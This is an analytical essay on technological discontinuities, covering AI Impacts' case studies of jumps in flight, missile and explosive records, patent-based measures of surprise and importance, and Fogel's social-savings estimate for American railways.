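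John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across the Atlantic in 1919 at an average of 106 knots, a jump that AI Impacts measures as 351 years of progress at the previous rate. If the earlier trend was linear, these figures imply that liners had been gaining about 0.2 knots a year.

The 351-year figure measures the error of someone who looked only at the record for crossing the ocean, which ships had held until then. People who followed aviation were not that far off, because the *Daily Mail* had offered a large prize for the flight and several teams prepared to attempt it as soon as the First World War ended. A discontinuity is therefore evidence of surprise only if people at the time were relying on the trend that broke.

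### How a threshold releases a jump

The speed record for crossing the Atlantic jumped in 1919 because an aeroplane then had enough range to make the crossing, not because aeroplanes had suddenly become faster. AI Impacts found only one jump in airspeed records between 1903 and 1976 equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, a 19-year jump in 1956.

The Wright brothers' 1903 machine flew at up to about 30 miles an hour. Grace calculates that if it could have crossed the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been about six years ahead of the trend for ships, too little to count as even a moderate discontinuity. But it could fly only hundreds of feet, and a non-stop crossing required about 1,600 miles. Over the next sixteen years, designers improved both speed and range, but the gains in speed affected the Atlantic record only when range reached 1,600 miles, so they all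 appeared in it at once. A few weeks before Alcock and Brown's non-stop flight, an aeroplane had crossed in several hops, but it took more than ten days, longer than a good liner.

A threshold produces a jump only if the new technology improves quickly enough to be well ahead of the old one by the time it meets the threshold. If designers had extended the range of aeroplanes sooner and increased their speed later, the first one to cross the ocean might have travelled at about the speed of a ship, and the record would have stayed smooth.

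For missiles, range and speed are even more closely linked. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so how far it goes depends on how fast it is moving when its engines stop. Ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a projectile launched at 45 degrees with speed v travels a distance of

R = v² ÷ g

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Its horizontal speed is v ÷ √2. To cover 1,600 miles, it must move horizontally at about 7,000 knots. An airliner of 1945 had crossed the Atlantic at 288 knots, so no ballistic missile could enter the record with a small improvement.

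The Soviet R-7 made the first successful test flight of an intercontinental missile in August 1957. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates its speed at about 10,000 knots, a jump equal to about 500 years of progress at the previous rate. The speed is uncertain, but the researchers are confident that the jump was at least a century, because a smaller jump would mean a horizontal speed below 2,314 knots, and the missile would then have come down within 300 kilometres. Grace roughly calculates that the shortest time for a weapon to travel between Moscow and New York fell from about 14 hours to 24 minutes.

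Grace argues that someone watching the right trends could have forecast this jump. Rockets were gaining speed faster than aeroplanes, and the equation gives the speed at which a rocket could reach another continent. A forecaster could therefore have predicted that the record would jump by thousands of knots when rockets reached that speed. The date was harder to predict because it depended on how much governments would spend, which Vannevar Bush had misjudged in 1945. Grace made this argument long after the event and cites no one who made the forecast at the time, so she shows only that the forecast was possible.

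### New physics

A forecaster could not have predicted the power of nuclear weapons by extending the trend in explosives. Engineers compare explosives by how much TNT would do the same job as a given weight of the material. By this measure, Grace reports, explosives improved from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, and an early nuclear bomb reached about 4,500 in 1945. The earlier improvement was 0.14 per cent a year, and at that rate going from 2 to 4,500 would take about 5,600 years. With fuller data, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, and a different fit to the earlier trend gives more than 3,000.

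Nuclear weapons also involve a threshold, since a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, but AI Impacts doubts that this explains the size of the jump. It points instead to the enormous difference between the energy in atomic nuclei and in chemical bonds. A forecaster could follow the improvement of smaller rockets before the missile, but there were no smaller nuclear explosives to follow.

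The timing of a discovery also matters. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* argues that nuclear weapons were already worth paying for when people discovered they were possible. The United States began work almost as soon as it realised a bomb was feasible, and spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. If physicists had understood fission fifty years earlier, when the world was poorer, progress towards the bomb might have been slower, and people would have had more time to anticipate it.

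Superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature, show that the biggest jump and the biggest surprise can come from different discoveries. Physicists thought the leading theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at roughly that limit. The material itself surprised theorists, but its temperature was only 26 years ahead of the record's trend, and AI Impacts did not judge the jump robust. The following year a related ceramic passed 90 kelvin, a robust jump of 140 years. Physicists knew by then that such ceramics could superconduct, so many may have found the larger jump easier to believe.

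### Jumps that changed little

The Paris Gun, which German forces used to shell Paris from 75 miles away, sent its shells about 25 miles up. Grace gives the earlier altitude record as around one mile, although the project's table lists a balloon at 7,280 metres, or about 4.5 miles, in 1803. The gun far exceeded both figures, but it was a poor weapon. Its shells were small, its barrel needed frequent replacement, and it could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city. Grace suggests that engineers might have been able to build such a gun for some time, and that nobody thought it worthwhile until Germany wanted to frighten Parisians.

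The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the *Great Eastern* to carry passengers to the Far East and Australia. The ship was about six times larger by volume than any other afloat, but there was never enough traffic to put it on that route. Its owners expected to earn $700,000 from its first American voyage but took in $120,000. They sold it after years of losses. Its most useful work was laying cables, including the one laid in 1866.

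*Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022), also from AI Impacts, concludes that many records for ships and buildings fell mainly because somebody had the money and desire to build something big. Such records show what people chose to build, which can be well short of what they could have built.

### Changes without a robust jump

Some famous inventions show no robust jump in the records that AI Impacts examined. After the printing press was invented, the price of books in England fell sharply, but it had fallen by a similar amount not long before, apparently because paper had replaced parchment. The clearest change was in the growth of book production in western Europe, which had been doubling every 104 years and afterwards doubled every 43. AI Impacts measured jumps in output around that time, but could not call them robust because it had only one data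 point every fifty or a hundred years.

The evidence on penicillin comes from syphilis, one of its main early uses. American deaths from the disease were already falling quickly before penicillin could have been in wide use. An earlier syphilis drug was nicknamed the "magic bullet", and penicillin's main advantage over it seems to have been that it was less unpleasant to take. This is weak evidence about penicillin as a whole, since doctors used it against many other infections.

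Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 may have produced a jump equivalent to 10 to 25 years of progress in the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day. The data are too poor for this jump to count as robust. Two obscure gins from 1747 and 1788 seem to have produced much larger jumps. American cotton production grew equally fast before and after Whitney's invention, and people kept using other methods for at least sixty years.

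Less famous advances often come shortly before a famous one. Korzekwa writes that this repeatedly surprised him, because the earlier progress was fast enough to shrink or remove the jump he had expected to find. For example, the laser appeared in 1960, but in the 1940s explosions in argon gas had already produced flashes of light about a thousand years ahead of the earlier trend in brightness.

Korzekwa also finds that the first version of a new technology is usually almost useless, and that rapid improvement follows. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and Alcock and Brown crash-landed in Ireland. He offers these patterns as impressions and puts the chance that at least one is mostly wrong at about 50 per cent, but the history of air travel fits well. Mass air travel across the Atlantic began only in 1945, according to Air & Space Magazine's *The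 Dawn of Transatlantic Flight*. In 1950, 31 years after the jump in the speed record, 312,000 passengers flew across.

### Why minor features jump more often

Grace's data suggest one reason why jumps and importance often do not coincide. She separated features of a product, such as the size of a ship, from measures closer to its purpose or overall value. The 16 records of product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, including those that were not robust, while the other 22 records averaged 0.7. The three records of overall value had none, although they were also among the hardest to measure.

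One explanation is that people work hardest on the features that matter most to them and look for every small improvement, so those features improve steadily. A neglected feature can stay far below what is possible until somebody tries to improve it. The Atlantic record gives this some support, because ships improved in small steps while their owners were competing for the Blue Riband.

Nuclear weapons fit this explanation too. Their explosive power for a given weight jumped by the equivalent of thousands of years of earlier progress, but it is unclear whether they were cheaper for the same explosive power. AI Impacts estimates that an additional bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT it could replace, in 2014 money. A ton of TNT had cost about $10,500 in 1920. Including development costs raises the nuclear figure to about $111,000. The comparison is rough, partly because the price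 of TNT leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. Cost also doesn't reflect the fact that a single aircraft could now destroy a city.

### Changing the curve

The size of a jump also depends on the curve used to describe earlier progress. No long record exists of the largest ships of all kinds, so AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* compares the *Great Eastern* with the largest warships of the Royal Navy. This comparison is reasonable because the largest ship in the world three years earlier was only slightly bigger than the largest of those warships. If naval ships were growing exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was 416 years ahead of the trend in tonnage, an old measure of cargo capacity, and 407 years ahead in weight.

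But another curve fits the naval data better:

tonnage = (1 ÷ (c × year + d))^(1/3)

A hyperbolic curve fitted to the data rises faster and faster until it becomes infinite in about 1869. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 years ahead of this curve in tonnage and 13 in weight.

The ship may still have been remarkable despite the smaller figures. In 1858 the tonnage curve was 11 years from reaching infinity, so even a ship a hundred times larger would have been at most 11 years ahead of it. The curve also failed as a forecast, because it predicted infinite tonnage in 1869.

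Another measure of the *Great Eastern*'s lead is how long other ships took to catch up. They took 41 years to exceed its length, 43 to exceed its gross tonnage and 55 to exceed its passenger capacity. Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress*, which uses length, also gives a discontinuity of about 40 years. The exponential trend therefore greatly overstated the ship's lead, and the hyperbolic trend greatly understated it.

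*Description vs simulated prediction* distinguishes describing how progress happened from asking what a forecaster would have predicted at the time. Many of AI Impacts' records show a clear trend before the jump, so both approaches lead to the same calculation. The *Great Eastern* is a harder case because a forecaster in 1857 would have had to choose between two curves that implied very different predictions.

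This problem probably affects other records. Ten trends looked linear at some times and exponential at others, and all ten contained discontinuities. Trends with a consistent shape were about half as likely to contain one. Some of the measured jumps may therefore reflect the difficulty of finding the right curve.

### Changing the metric

AI Impacts either found no large robust jump or did not examine a suitable record for five of the seven test technologies. The other two, the telegraph and the aeroplane, produced large robust jumps in Atlantic crossings, but not in other measures of their performance.

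| Technology | Record | Jumps of more than ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Railway | No case study | |
| Telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 and 1,335 years |
| Telegraph, telephone and later systems | Information carried, multiplied by distance, 1840–2015 | None |
| Automobile | Land speed | None on one linear trend; 12 to 25 years on several shorter ones |
| Aeroplane | Speed of crossing the Atlantic, to 1919 | 351 years |
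| Aeroplane | Airspeed, 1903–1976 | 19 years, in 1956 |
| Radio | Message speed | Probably none |
| Internet | Capacity of Atlantic cables, 1956–2018 | None |

The land speed records are weak evidence about ordinary cars, since jet-propelled vehicles set several of them. The smooth growth of cable capacity is also weak evidence about the internet, which surprised people mainly through its uses. A researcher could inflate the number of jumps by inventing narrower records, so Grace prefers to count events when giving totals. Even then, someone has to decide which records are interesting enough to examine.

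### Does it matter whether progress was continuous?

Some critics think the distinction is of little use. They argue that a historian who searches long enough can usually find some quantity that rose smoothly before a great change. The number of cases in an epidemic follows a smooth curve, but most people experience the epidemic as sudden. On this view, it matters more whether a change was abrupt for the people who had to respond to it. British shipbuilders could watch warships grow year by year, but most people in Japan knew nothing of this progress before American steam warships arrived in 1853.

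The same history can look smooth or sudden depending on the timescale. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* gives the example of world economic output over the past 10,000 years, which fits a single hyperbolic curve, so one could call its growth continuous. But on a scale of millennia, the Industrial Revolution seems sudden.

AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* argues that finding measures that do not change abruptly can help people avoid surprises, because forecasters can extrapolate them. For example, forecasters who tracked only the speed of aircraft across the Atlantic would have had no warning of the missile, but they could have had one by tracking the speed of rockets.

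Finding a smooth curve afterwards refutes the critics only if people could have known at the time which measure to watch. Rocket engineers were already recording speed and range, and the physics connecting them was well known. But the cost of explosives would not have helped anyone predict Hiroshima, even if it later proved to be the measure that changed least.

Even a reliable forecast may leave too little time to act on it. For this reason, an AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French research centre, distinguishes how continuous progress is from how fast it is, since fast progress can be predictable and slow progress can include sudden breakthroughs. A government that had correctly forecast in 1950 how fast the missile would be would still have had to work out how to respond to an attack that could arrive in under half an hour.

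## Surprise computed from patents and papers

AI Impacts chose many of its cases because they looked like jumps. Patents and journal articles cover a much broader range, including thousands of forgotten inventions and findings. Several research teams have used them to calculate how surprising an invention or paper was without asking for anyone's opinion.

Researchers who compute surprise from patents and papers treat an invention as a combination of things that already exist. *Suspense and Surprise in the Book of Technology* (Kwon, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of Edison's incandescent lamp, whose patent falls into four official classes: compositions of material (for the carbon), the shaping of nonmetallic articles (for the filament), distillation (for the inert gas) and electric lamps. A statistical model estimates which combinations are likely to come next, based on what earlier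 inventors combined. When an improbable combination appears, the researchers class it as surprising.

### Links between patent classes

Kwon and colleagues used 8,884,966 American patents, sorted into 438 classes such as telegraphy and nanotechnology. Two classes become linked when a patent first falls into both.

Their preprint gives the first year of the data as 1840 in two places and 1940 in another. The earlier date must be right, because data starting in 1940 would contain only about 6.9 million patents. The American patent office numbers its patents in sequence, and the numbers rose from about 2.2 million in 1940 to 9.1 million in 2015, according to an online appendix by Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues.

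The model predicts the number of patents that will combine classes A and B:

N̂_AB = N_A × N_B × exp(c₀ + c₁S_AB)

N_A and N_B are the numbers of patents in each class, so doubling the size of one class doubles the prediction. S_AB measures how similar the two classes are, and c₀ and c₁ are constants that the researchers estimate from existing links. To measure similarity, they used word2vec, a program that finds words used in similar contexts, but treated each patent as a sentence and each class as a word. Telegraphy and television are similar by this measure because inventors combine them with many of the same classes. The program can compare two classes even if no patent has combined them.

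The preprint's table of estimates lists a coefficient of −6.711 for similarity and a constant of 3.253. As printed, these estimates mean that inventors are less likely to combine similar classes, which contradicts the model's logic. The two numbers are probably swapped. If so, raising the similarity of two classes by 0.3 multiplies the predicted number of links by about 2.7.

Next, the researchers rank all the pairs in each year and convert the ranks to a "belief score" between 0 and 1. A score of 0.68 means that the model predicts more links for this pair than for 68 per cent of the others. It does not mean that a link has a 68 per cent chance of forming. They chose 0.68 as the threshold for predicting a link because it gave the best balance between catching real links and raising false alarms. They then defined two terms:

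- **Suspense.** The score exceeded 0.68 at least once before the link formed. The level of suspense is the number of years between the first time it did so and the link.
- **Surprise.** The score was below 0.68 in the year before the link formed. The level of surprise is the gap between that score and 0.68.

Suppose nobody has yet patented anything that combines brewing with refrigeration. The pair's score first passes the threshold of 0.68 in 1874, when it reaches 0.71. It stays above the threshold for some years, then falls to 0.60 in 1884. In 1885 an inventor patents a refrigerated brewing vat. The link counts as both 11 years of suspense (1885 − 1874) and a surprise of 0.08 (0.68 − 0.60). It would have counted only as suspense if the patent had come in 1878, while the score was still above the threshold, and only as a surprise if the score had never passed 0.68.

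### How many links were surprising?

The 438 classes form 95,703 possible pairs, and inventors had linked 63,696 of them by 2015. Of these links, 53,533 counted as suspense and 16,723 as surprises; 9,131 counted as both.

| Classification | Links | Share of all links |
|---|---|---|
| Suspense only | 44,402 | 70% |
| Suspense and surprise | 9,131 | 14% |
| Surprise only | 7,592 | 12% |
| Neither | 2,571 | 4% |

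Kwon and colleagues call the last group "timely prediction", presumably because the score first passed the threshold only a year before the link.

About 26 per cent of the links were surprises, but the model had predicted more than half of those at some earlier date. Links it had never predicted made up only 12 per cent of the total. Which figure is the better measure of surprise depends on whether an invention still counts as unexpected if people once expected it and then gave up on it.

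Both figures also depend on how freely the model makes predictions. At any time, nobody had yet linked around 20,000 of the pairs it had predicted, so it predicts freely, much like the adventurous Panel B. Given one pair that is about to be linked and one that is not, the model scores the first higher about 77 per cent of the time. That is well above chance, but many of its "surprises" may be links that engineers in those fields could have predicted.

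### Do surprising links matter less?

Kwon and colleagues measured impact by the chance that a link would be among the top 5 per cent for citations from later patents within ten years, and by median market value, estimated from the stock market's reaction to the patent. Suspenseful links did better than the dataset as a whole on both measures, and the longer the suspense, the better they did. Surprising links did worse than the dataset as a whole on both, and the most surprising were the least likely to be highly cited.

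Kwon and colleagues suggest that society finds it easier to absorb inventions it has anticipated. But the size of the classes could produce the same result. The model multiplies the sizes of the two classes, so it predicts few links for small classes, and the links they do have will often count as surprises. A patent in a small class may also get fewer citations because fewer people are working on related inventions. The researchers describe no adjustment for this.

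Class size may also explain some of their other findings. They found surprises mostly around advanced fields such as nanotechnology and artificial intelligence, and suspense mostly around basic mechanical technologies. About 45 per cent of new connections followed the most common life cycle, in which a technology's surprising links peaked first, then its suspenseful links, and finally the number of patents that used it. Electric lamps followed this pattern. Because a young technology has few patents, the model would tend to produce this order even if early links surprised inventors and engineers no more than later ones.

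Kwon and colleagues also compared Edison with his rival Nikola Tesla. Edison's 1,084 patents created 153 new links, of which 78 (51 per cent) were surprises. Tesla's 112 patents created 50, including 33 surprises (66 per cent). Both men had a higher share of surprises among their new links than inventors in general, and Tesla made more new links per patent. This fits Edison's reputation for practical products and Tesla's for experimental ideas, but a comparison of two people, one of whom made only 50 links, is little more than an illustration. The counts also put each link in only one category, although the definitions allow a link to be in both.

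### Whole combinations

Shi and Evans reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* (2023). They studied 19.9 million biomedical papers, 541,448 physics papers and 6.5 million American patents. They compared novelty with citations only for work published up to 2000, so that citations had time to accumulate. This left 10.1 million biomedical papers, 148,786 physics papers and 2.4 million patents.

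Each paper received two surprise scores, one for its contents (its topics) and one for its contexts (the journals it cites). For patents, the contents were 158,073 narrow subclasses and the contexts were 496 broad classes. A new combination of journals is more likely than a new combination of topics to be one that nobody had considered, because the people who read one journal do not read the other. Specialists may have already tried a new combination of topics without success.

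The model assigns each topic a set of probabilities of belonging to various hidden fields, which it works out from earlier papers. An earlier version of the study, *Science and Technology Advance through Surprise* (Shi and Evans, 2019), writes out the formula for the novelty of a combination h:

novelty(h) = −log Σ_d Π_{i∈h} θ_id

Here θ_id is the probability that topic i belongs to field d. For each field, the formula multiplies these probabilities for all the topics in the combination. It then adds up the products and takes the negative logarithm. Novelty is higher when the topics are less likely to belong together.

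Suppose there are only two fields. Topic A has a 90 per cent chance of belonging to the first and a 10 per cent chance of belonging to the second. The chances are 80 and 20 per cent for topic B, and 10 and 90 per cent for topic C.

- A with B: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, so the novelty is −ln 0.74 = 0.30.
- A with C: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the novelty is −ln 0.18 = 1.71.

Unlike Kwon's model, this one can score a set of topics at once. But every extra topic adds another fraction to the product, so a paper with many topics tends to score as more novel than one with few.

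To check the model, Shi and Evans trained it on data up to a given date and showed it pairs of combinations, one from a real paper published the following year and one random. For this test they also accounted for each topic's popularity. The model scored the real combination of topics higher 98 per cent of the time in biomedicine, 97 per cent in physics and 95 per cent for patents. For contexts, the figures were 99, 88 and 83 per cent. The test is easier than it may seem, because most random sets of topics make no sense. Shi and Evans acknowledge that telling real papers from random ones is not the same as predicting everything researchers will publish.

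### Novelty and citations

Shi and Evans call a paper or patent a hit if it is among the 10 per cent most cited of its year. The most novel patents were about twice as likely as random ones to be hits. In biomedicine, papers with the most novel topics were twice as likely as random papers to be hits, and those with the most novel mixture of journals were four times as likely. Papers that were most novel in both ways were about five times as likely. A random paper has a 10 per cent chance of being a hit, so nearly half of the papers in that last group were hits.

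A 1985 paper introduced Fura-2, a fluorescent dye that binds to calcium. It was in the 99th percentile for novelty in both contexts and topics, and has more than 16,000 citations. A 1997 paper on searching protein and DNA databases was in the 97th percentile for contexts but only the 15th for topics. It combined computing and biology to produce a tool that a great many biologists went on to use, but it made no surprising biological discovery.

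Although the most novel patents were twice as likely to be hits, about four in five were not. The patent office keeps those on file, so they help fill the hardest cell to fill in the earlier grid, the one for unexpected inventions that changed little.

However, patent records and journals leave out the ideas that inventors abandoned and the papers that reviewers rejected. Shi and Evans warned in 2019 that a vast number of unusual combinations are nonsensical or bound to fail. Their results show that novel work does well if it is published, but give no reason to expect a randomly chosen strange idea to succeed.

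Shi and Evans also compared their scores with the tags scientists gave to papers they recommended on the website Faculty Opinions. Papers with novel topics were especially likely to be tagged "New finding", while papers with novel contexts were especially likely to be tagged "Controversial" or "Interesting hypothesis". This is some evidence that the scores reflect what specialists find unusual. But the scientists chose papers they admired and tagged them after publication, so the tags don't show what anyone expected beforehand.

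### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies examined American patents, but they differ in almost every other respect.

| | Kwon and colleagues | Shi and Evans (patents) |
|---|---|---|
| What they score | First link between two broad classes | Every patent's full combination |
| Period | 1840–2015 | 1976–2000 for the citation results |
| Effect of popularity | Links between small classes seem more surprising | Not part of the novelty score |
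| Measure of success | Top 5% for citations within 10 years; market value | Top 10% of the year, using all citations in the data |

The most important difference may be how the methods treat popularity. Shi and Evans include popularity when they predict which combinations will appear but leave it out when they calculate novelty, so the patents they rate most novel combine things that seldom go together, whether or not those things are popular. The links Kwon rates most surprising include many that score high only because one of the classes is small.

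The studies also examine different inventions. Kwon and colleagues count only the first time inventors link two classes, which happens less than once per hundred patents. Shi and Evans score every patent, including those that repeat an unusual combination others have already made work. *The field factor*, a study of novelty in science, treats whether a paper contains a new combination separately from how many ideas it combines and how far apart those ideas are. An invention can be novel in one of these ways and not in the others.

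Kwon and colleagues count citations for ten years, while Shi and Evans count them until their data end, several decades later for some patents. If other inventors are slow to take up unfamiliar ideas, the longer period favours novel patents. The difference in dates probably matters less than it appears to in the table, because the patent office has recorded citations consistently only since 1947, so Kwon and colleagues' citation results must come mostly from the later part of their data.

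*Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* offers another possible explanation. Among 17.9 million papers, the highest-impact work mostly combined earlier research in very conventional ways but included a few unusual combinations. Such papers were twice as likely as others to be highly cited. In Shi and Evans's model, a patent could score as novel because of one unusual element in a familiar design, while a link between two distant classes might have nothing familiar about it. But Shi and Evans found that the chance of a hit kept rising up to the most novel papers, which doesn't fit a simple rule that some novelty helps and too much hurts.

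The length of the citation period does not explain why surprising links also had lower market values. Small classes might, or investors might undervalue inventions they did not expect. To find out, researchers could score the same patents with both models, adjust for the size of each class, and use the same measure of success. Neither study does this, so there is not yet good reason to assume that surprising patents in general have more or less impact.

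### Radical tennis rackets

Another approach assesses novelty and impact separately and requires both. In *When is an invention really radical?*, Dahlin and Behrens define a successful radical invention as one that is novel, is unique and has an impact on future technology. Researchers can judge the first two before a product reaches the market, but they have to wait to judge the third.

Dahlin and Behrens applied these conditions to 581 tennis racket patents granted between 1971 and 2001, and six met them. Industry experts considered two of the six, the oversized racket and the wide-body racket, to be radical. The method may have misidentified the other four, or the experts may have overlooked their influence.

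Using this definition, researchers could list the potentially radical inventions of a given year and later count how many had an impact. That would provide a base rate, but only for impact on later technology. For example, a new tennis racket can influence all later rackets but have little effect on people who don't play tennis.

### Ranking patents by their words

Kelly, Papanikolaou, Seru and Taddy compared the texts of patents instead of their classes. In *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (2020), they define an important patent as one that differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones:

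importance = similarity to patents of the next 10 years ÷ similarity to patents of the previous 5 years

Two patents count as similar if they use the same distinctive words in similar proportions. A word gets more weight if few patents had used it before the earlier of the two patents. Tesla's motor patent of 1888 was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current", so later patents that use the phrase add a lot to the score of Tesla's patent. If the researchers had weighted words by how common they are today, the phrase would have counted for little, because Tesla's successors made it common.

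They applied the method to more than nine million patents and tested it on about 250 that various lists describe as historically significant. On average, the method ranked these above 74 per cent of all patents, while ranking by citations put them above only 54 per cent. After an adjustment for differences between years, the gap is smaller, with averages of 78 and 75 per cent.

Kelly and colleagues' appendix lists the ranks of individual patents, including several for the test technologies. A rank of 97 means the patent scored higher than 97 per cent of the others.

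| Technology | Patent | Rank among all patents | Rank after adjusting for year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph | Samuel Morse, Morse code, 1840 | 3 | 3 |
| Telegraph | Samuel Morse, telegraph wire, 1843 | 97 | 99 |
| Telegraph | Samuel Morse, telegraph battery, 1846 | 100 | 99 |
| Telephone | Alexander Graham Bell, 1876 | 100 | 100 |
| Automobile | George Selden, 1895 | 69 | 87 |
| Radio | Guglielmo Marconi, 1897 | 83 | 87 |
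| Aeroplane | Orville Wright, 1906 | 100 | 100 |

The railway and the internet are harder to represent with a single patent, but some railway improvements ranked in the top 1 per cent and several computer-network patents scored highly.

The telegraph's rank depends entirely on which of Morse's patents is used to represent it. Some other ranks are odd too. A board game that Milton Bradley patented in 1866 scores 100 on both measures, the same as the telephone and the aeroplane. Frank Whittle's jet engine scores 17, or 31 after the adjustment. Kelly and colleagues note that their measure may underrate inventions that took a long time to become influential, and that errors in the digitised text can make a patent seem less similar to others than it is.

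A high rank also doesn't show that an invention was unexpected, because the formula combines novelty with influence. Elias Howe's sewing machine patent of 1846 had no close predecessors in the previous five years and sixteen close successors in the next five. Bell's patent of 1875, which led to the telephone, had eleven close successors and still ranks at 99, although it resembled four earlier telegraph patents. Readers of those four patents would have found it less surprising than its rank suggests.

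### Citations and impact

Later inventors can use an idea without citing the patent. Bell's main telephone patent of 1876 got its first recorded citation in 1956 and had only ten by March 2018, according to Kelly and colleagues. Patents can also get citations for odd reasons. In 2002 a five-year-old boy received a patent for a way of swinging on a swing, and it had 11 citations by 2018. Some were in patents about proteins that bind to DNA, and patent examiners had added many of them.

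Text-based measures seem to track economic effects better than citations do. Kelly and colleagues counted the "breakthrough" patents in each industry, defined as the top 10 per cent by importance. Industries with more of them had faster growth in productivity (output per worker or per unit of input) in the following years. The same index built from citations had no statistically significant relation to productivity growth. The text-based result is a correlation, so it does not show what would have happened without any particular invention. It also leaves out effects on things like courtship or war.

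Some newer research tries to predict impact, and it has similar problems. *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* uses expected citations as a stand-in for impact, but acknowledges that citations don't fully capture originality or usefulness for technology and policy. Its model covers only concepts that appear at least nine times in the literature, so it may miss promising ones that are just emerging.

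### What the models cannot find surprising

Kwon's model has the same difficulty with new concepts. It can detect a new link between existing classes, but not an invention that belongs to no class, so it is least able to measure the most radical inventions. MacIntyre's argument about the wheel applies here, because a model can't list a combination that includes an idea nobody has had.

The classes also involve hindsight. They include nanotechnology and artificial intelligence, which nobody in 1840 would have listed as fields of invention, so a model that uses them to score nineteenth-century inventions divides technology differently from how people did at the time.

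No one at the time held the beliefs that the "belief score" describes. Langley's backers expected manned flight because they had seen his models fly, and Newcomb rejected it because of an argument about weight. A model that counts patents uses neither kind of evidence. Its scores could usefully estimate what a well-read observer might have expected, but someone would have to compare them with written predictions, such as those in the forecasting studies, to find out.

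Finally, many discoveries enter the patent record late or not at all. Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, but the X-ray patents on Kelly's list are William Coolidge's 1916 and 1917 patents for improved tubes. Enrico Fermi's patent for an atomic reactor was issued in 1955, thirteen years after the first chain reaction in Chicago. Kwon and colleagues date each link by the patent's year of issue, so their model would date any new link in Fermi's patent to 1955, ten years after the bombing of Hiroshima.

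## Impact measured against a world without the technology

Patent citations show how much later inventors used an idea, but not how much a country gained from it. To measure that gain, economic historians try to estimate how well the country would have done without the technology. Like David Edgerton, they don't accept wide use alone as evidence that a technology mattered.

### Use and value

The American economic historian Robert Fogel applied this argument to the railway. In a 1962 article, *Railroads in American Economic Growth*, he accepted that the railways' victory over canals and rivers was "beyond dispute". But he argued that shippers would have switched even if trains had been only slightly cheaper than boats, in which case nearly all freight would have gone by rail and the country would have gained almost nothing.

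Fogel therefore estimated what he called the social saving. Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, defines this as the extra amount that society would have to pay to do the same things without the innovation:

social saving = (unit cost of the alternative − unit cost of the new technology) × quantity after the innovation

Suppose a country with a national income of $5 billion sends 10 billion ton-miles of freight by rail each year, at 1 cent per ton-mile. If canals would have charged 1.5 cents, the social saving is $50 million, or 1 per cent of national income. If the only other way to move the same freight was by horse-drawn wagon at 15 cents, the saving is $1.4 billion, or 28 per cent.

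The estimated impact of a technology depends heavily on what people would have used instead. Leunig reports that Gerben Bakker used the same method to estimate the social saving from cinema in the United States and Britain in 1938, with live entertainment as the alternative. The saving was 2.3 per cent of GDP in the United States but only 0.32 per cent in Britain, partly because live entertainment was much cheaper in Britain. Estimates of the social saving from railway freight are around 4 or 5 per cent of national income in Britain and the United States, but roughly 20 to 40 per cent in Mexico and Brazil, which had few canals.

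The busiest railway lines were not the most valuable. Albert Fishlow, who studied American railways at about the same time as Fogel, attributed only 8 per cent of their social saving to the trunk lines, which carried a large share of the traffic but mostly along routes that already had good canals.

### Fogel's America without railways

In his 1964 book *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, Fogel estimated what it would have cost to move the farm produce of 1890 by water and wagon. He treated long-distance and local journeys separately.

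Fogel compared rail and water routes from the Midwest to the East and South, using a sample of 30 pairs of cities. He added the hidden costs of water transport, such as lost cargoes, slower delivery and canals that froze in winter. The economic historian Lance Davis points out that Fogel never solved the mathematical problem of finding the cheapest routes, and instead used the routes he assumed the solution would contain.

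For journeys from farms to local markets, the main alternative was the wagon, which was far more expensive. Fogel assumed that farmers would abandon all land more than 40 miles from a navigable waterway, so the country would lose the whole rent from that land. Donaldson and Hornbeck (2013), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, a working paper that shares the book's title, set out his results:

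| Source of loss | Annual loss | Share of GNP |
|---|---|---|
| Dearer long-distance transport | $73 million | 0.6% |
| Land more than 40 miles from water | $154 million | 1.3% |
| Dearer local transport elsewhere | $94 million | 0.8% |
| **Total** | **$321 million** | **2.7%** |

Fogel then extended the estimate to all freight, but not to passengers, and concluded from this rough calculation that the railways were worth at most 4.7 per cent of GNP. He also used detailed maps to plan 37 extra canals, totalling 5,000 miles, that Americans might have built instead. He thought these canals would have prevented 30 per cent of the loss on local journeys.

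Davis summarises Fogel's book as concluding that, without railways, Americans would have reached the income per head of 1 January 1890 three months later, by 31 March. This delay seems too short for Fogel's main estimates, because making up a loss of 2.7 per cent in three months would require growth of more than 10 per cent a year. It is closer to the delay implied by the 0.6 per cent loss on long-distance transport alone.

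### Fixed demand and missing benefits

The social saving formula assumes that people would move the same quantity of goods at any price. In the invented example, few farmers would really pay 15 cents per ton-mile when they were used to paying 1 cent. They would ship less, and so would lose less than the formula implies. If total spending on transport stays the same as the price changes, Leunig's formula for the correction reduces to:

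gain to users ÷ social saving = ln(r) ÷ (r − 1)

Here r is the old price divided by the new one. With canals as the alternative, r is 1.5 and the gain falls only from 1 per cent of national income to 0.8 per cent. With wagons as the alternative, r is 15 and the gain falls from 28 per cent to 5.4 per cent. Leunig concludes that the social saving is a reasonable measure for microinventions but can be far too high for macroinventions, which may cut prices dramatically and create most of their own demand.

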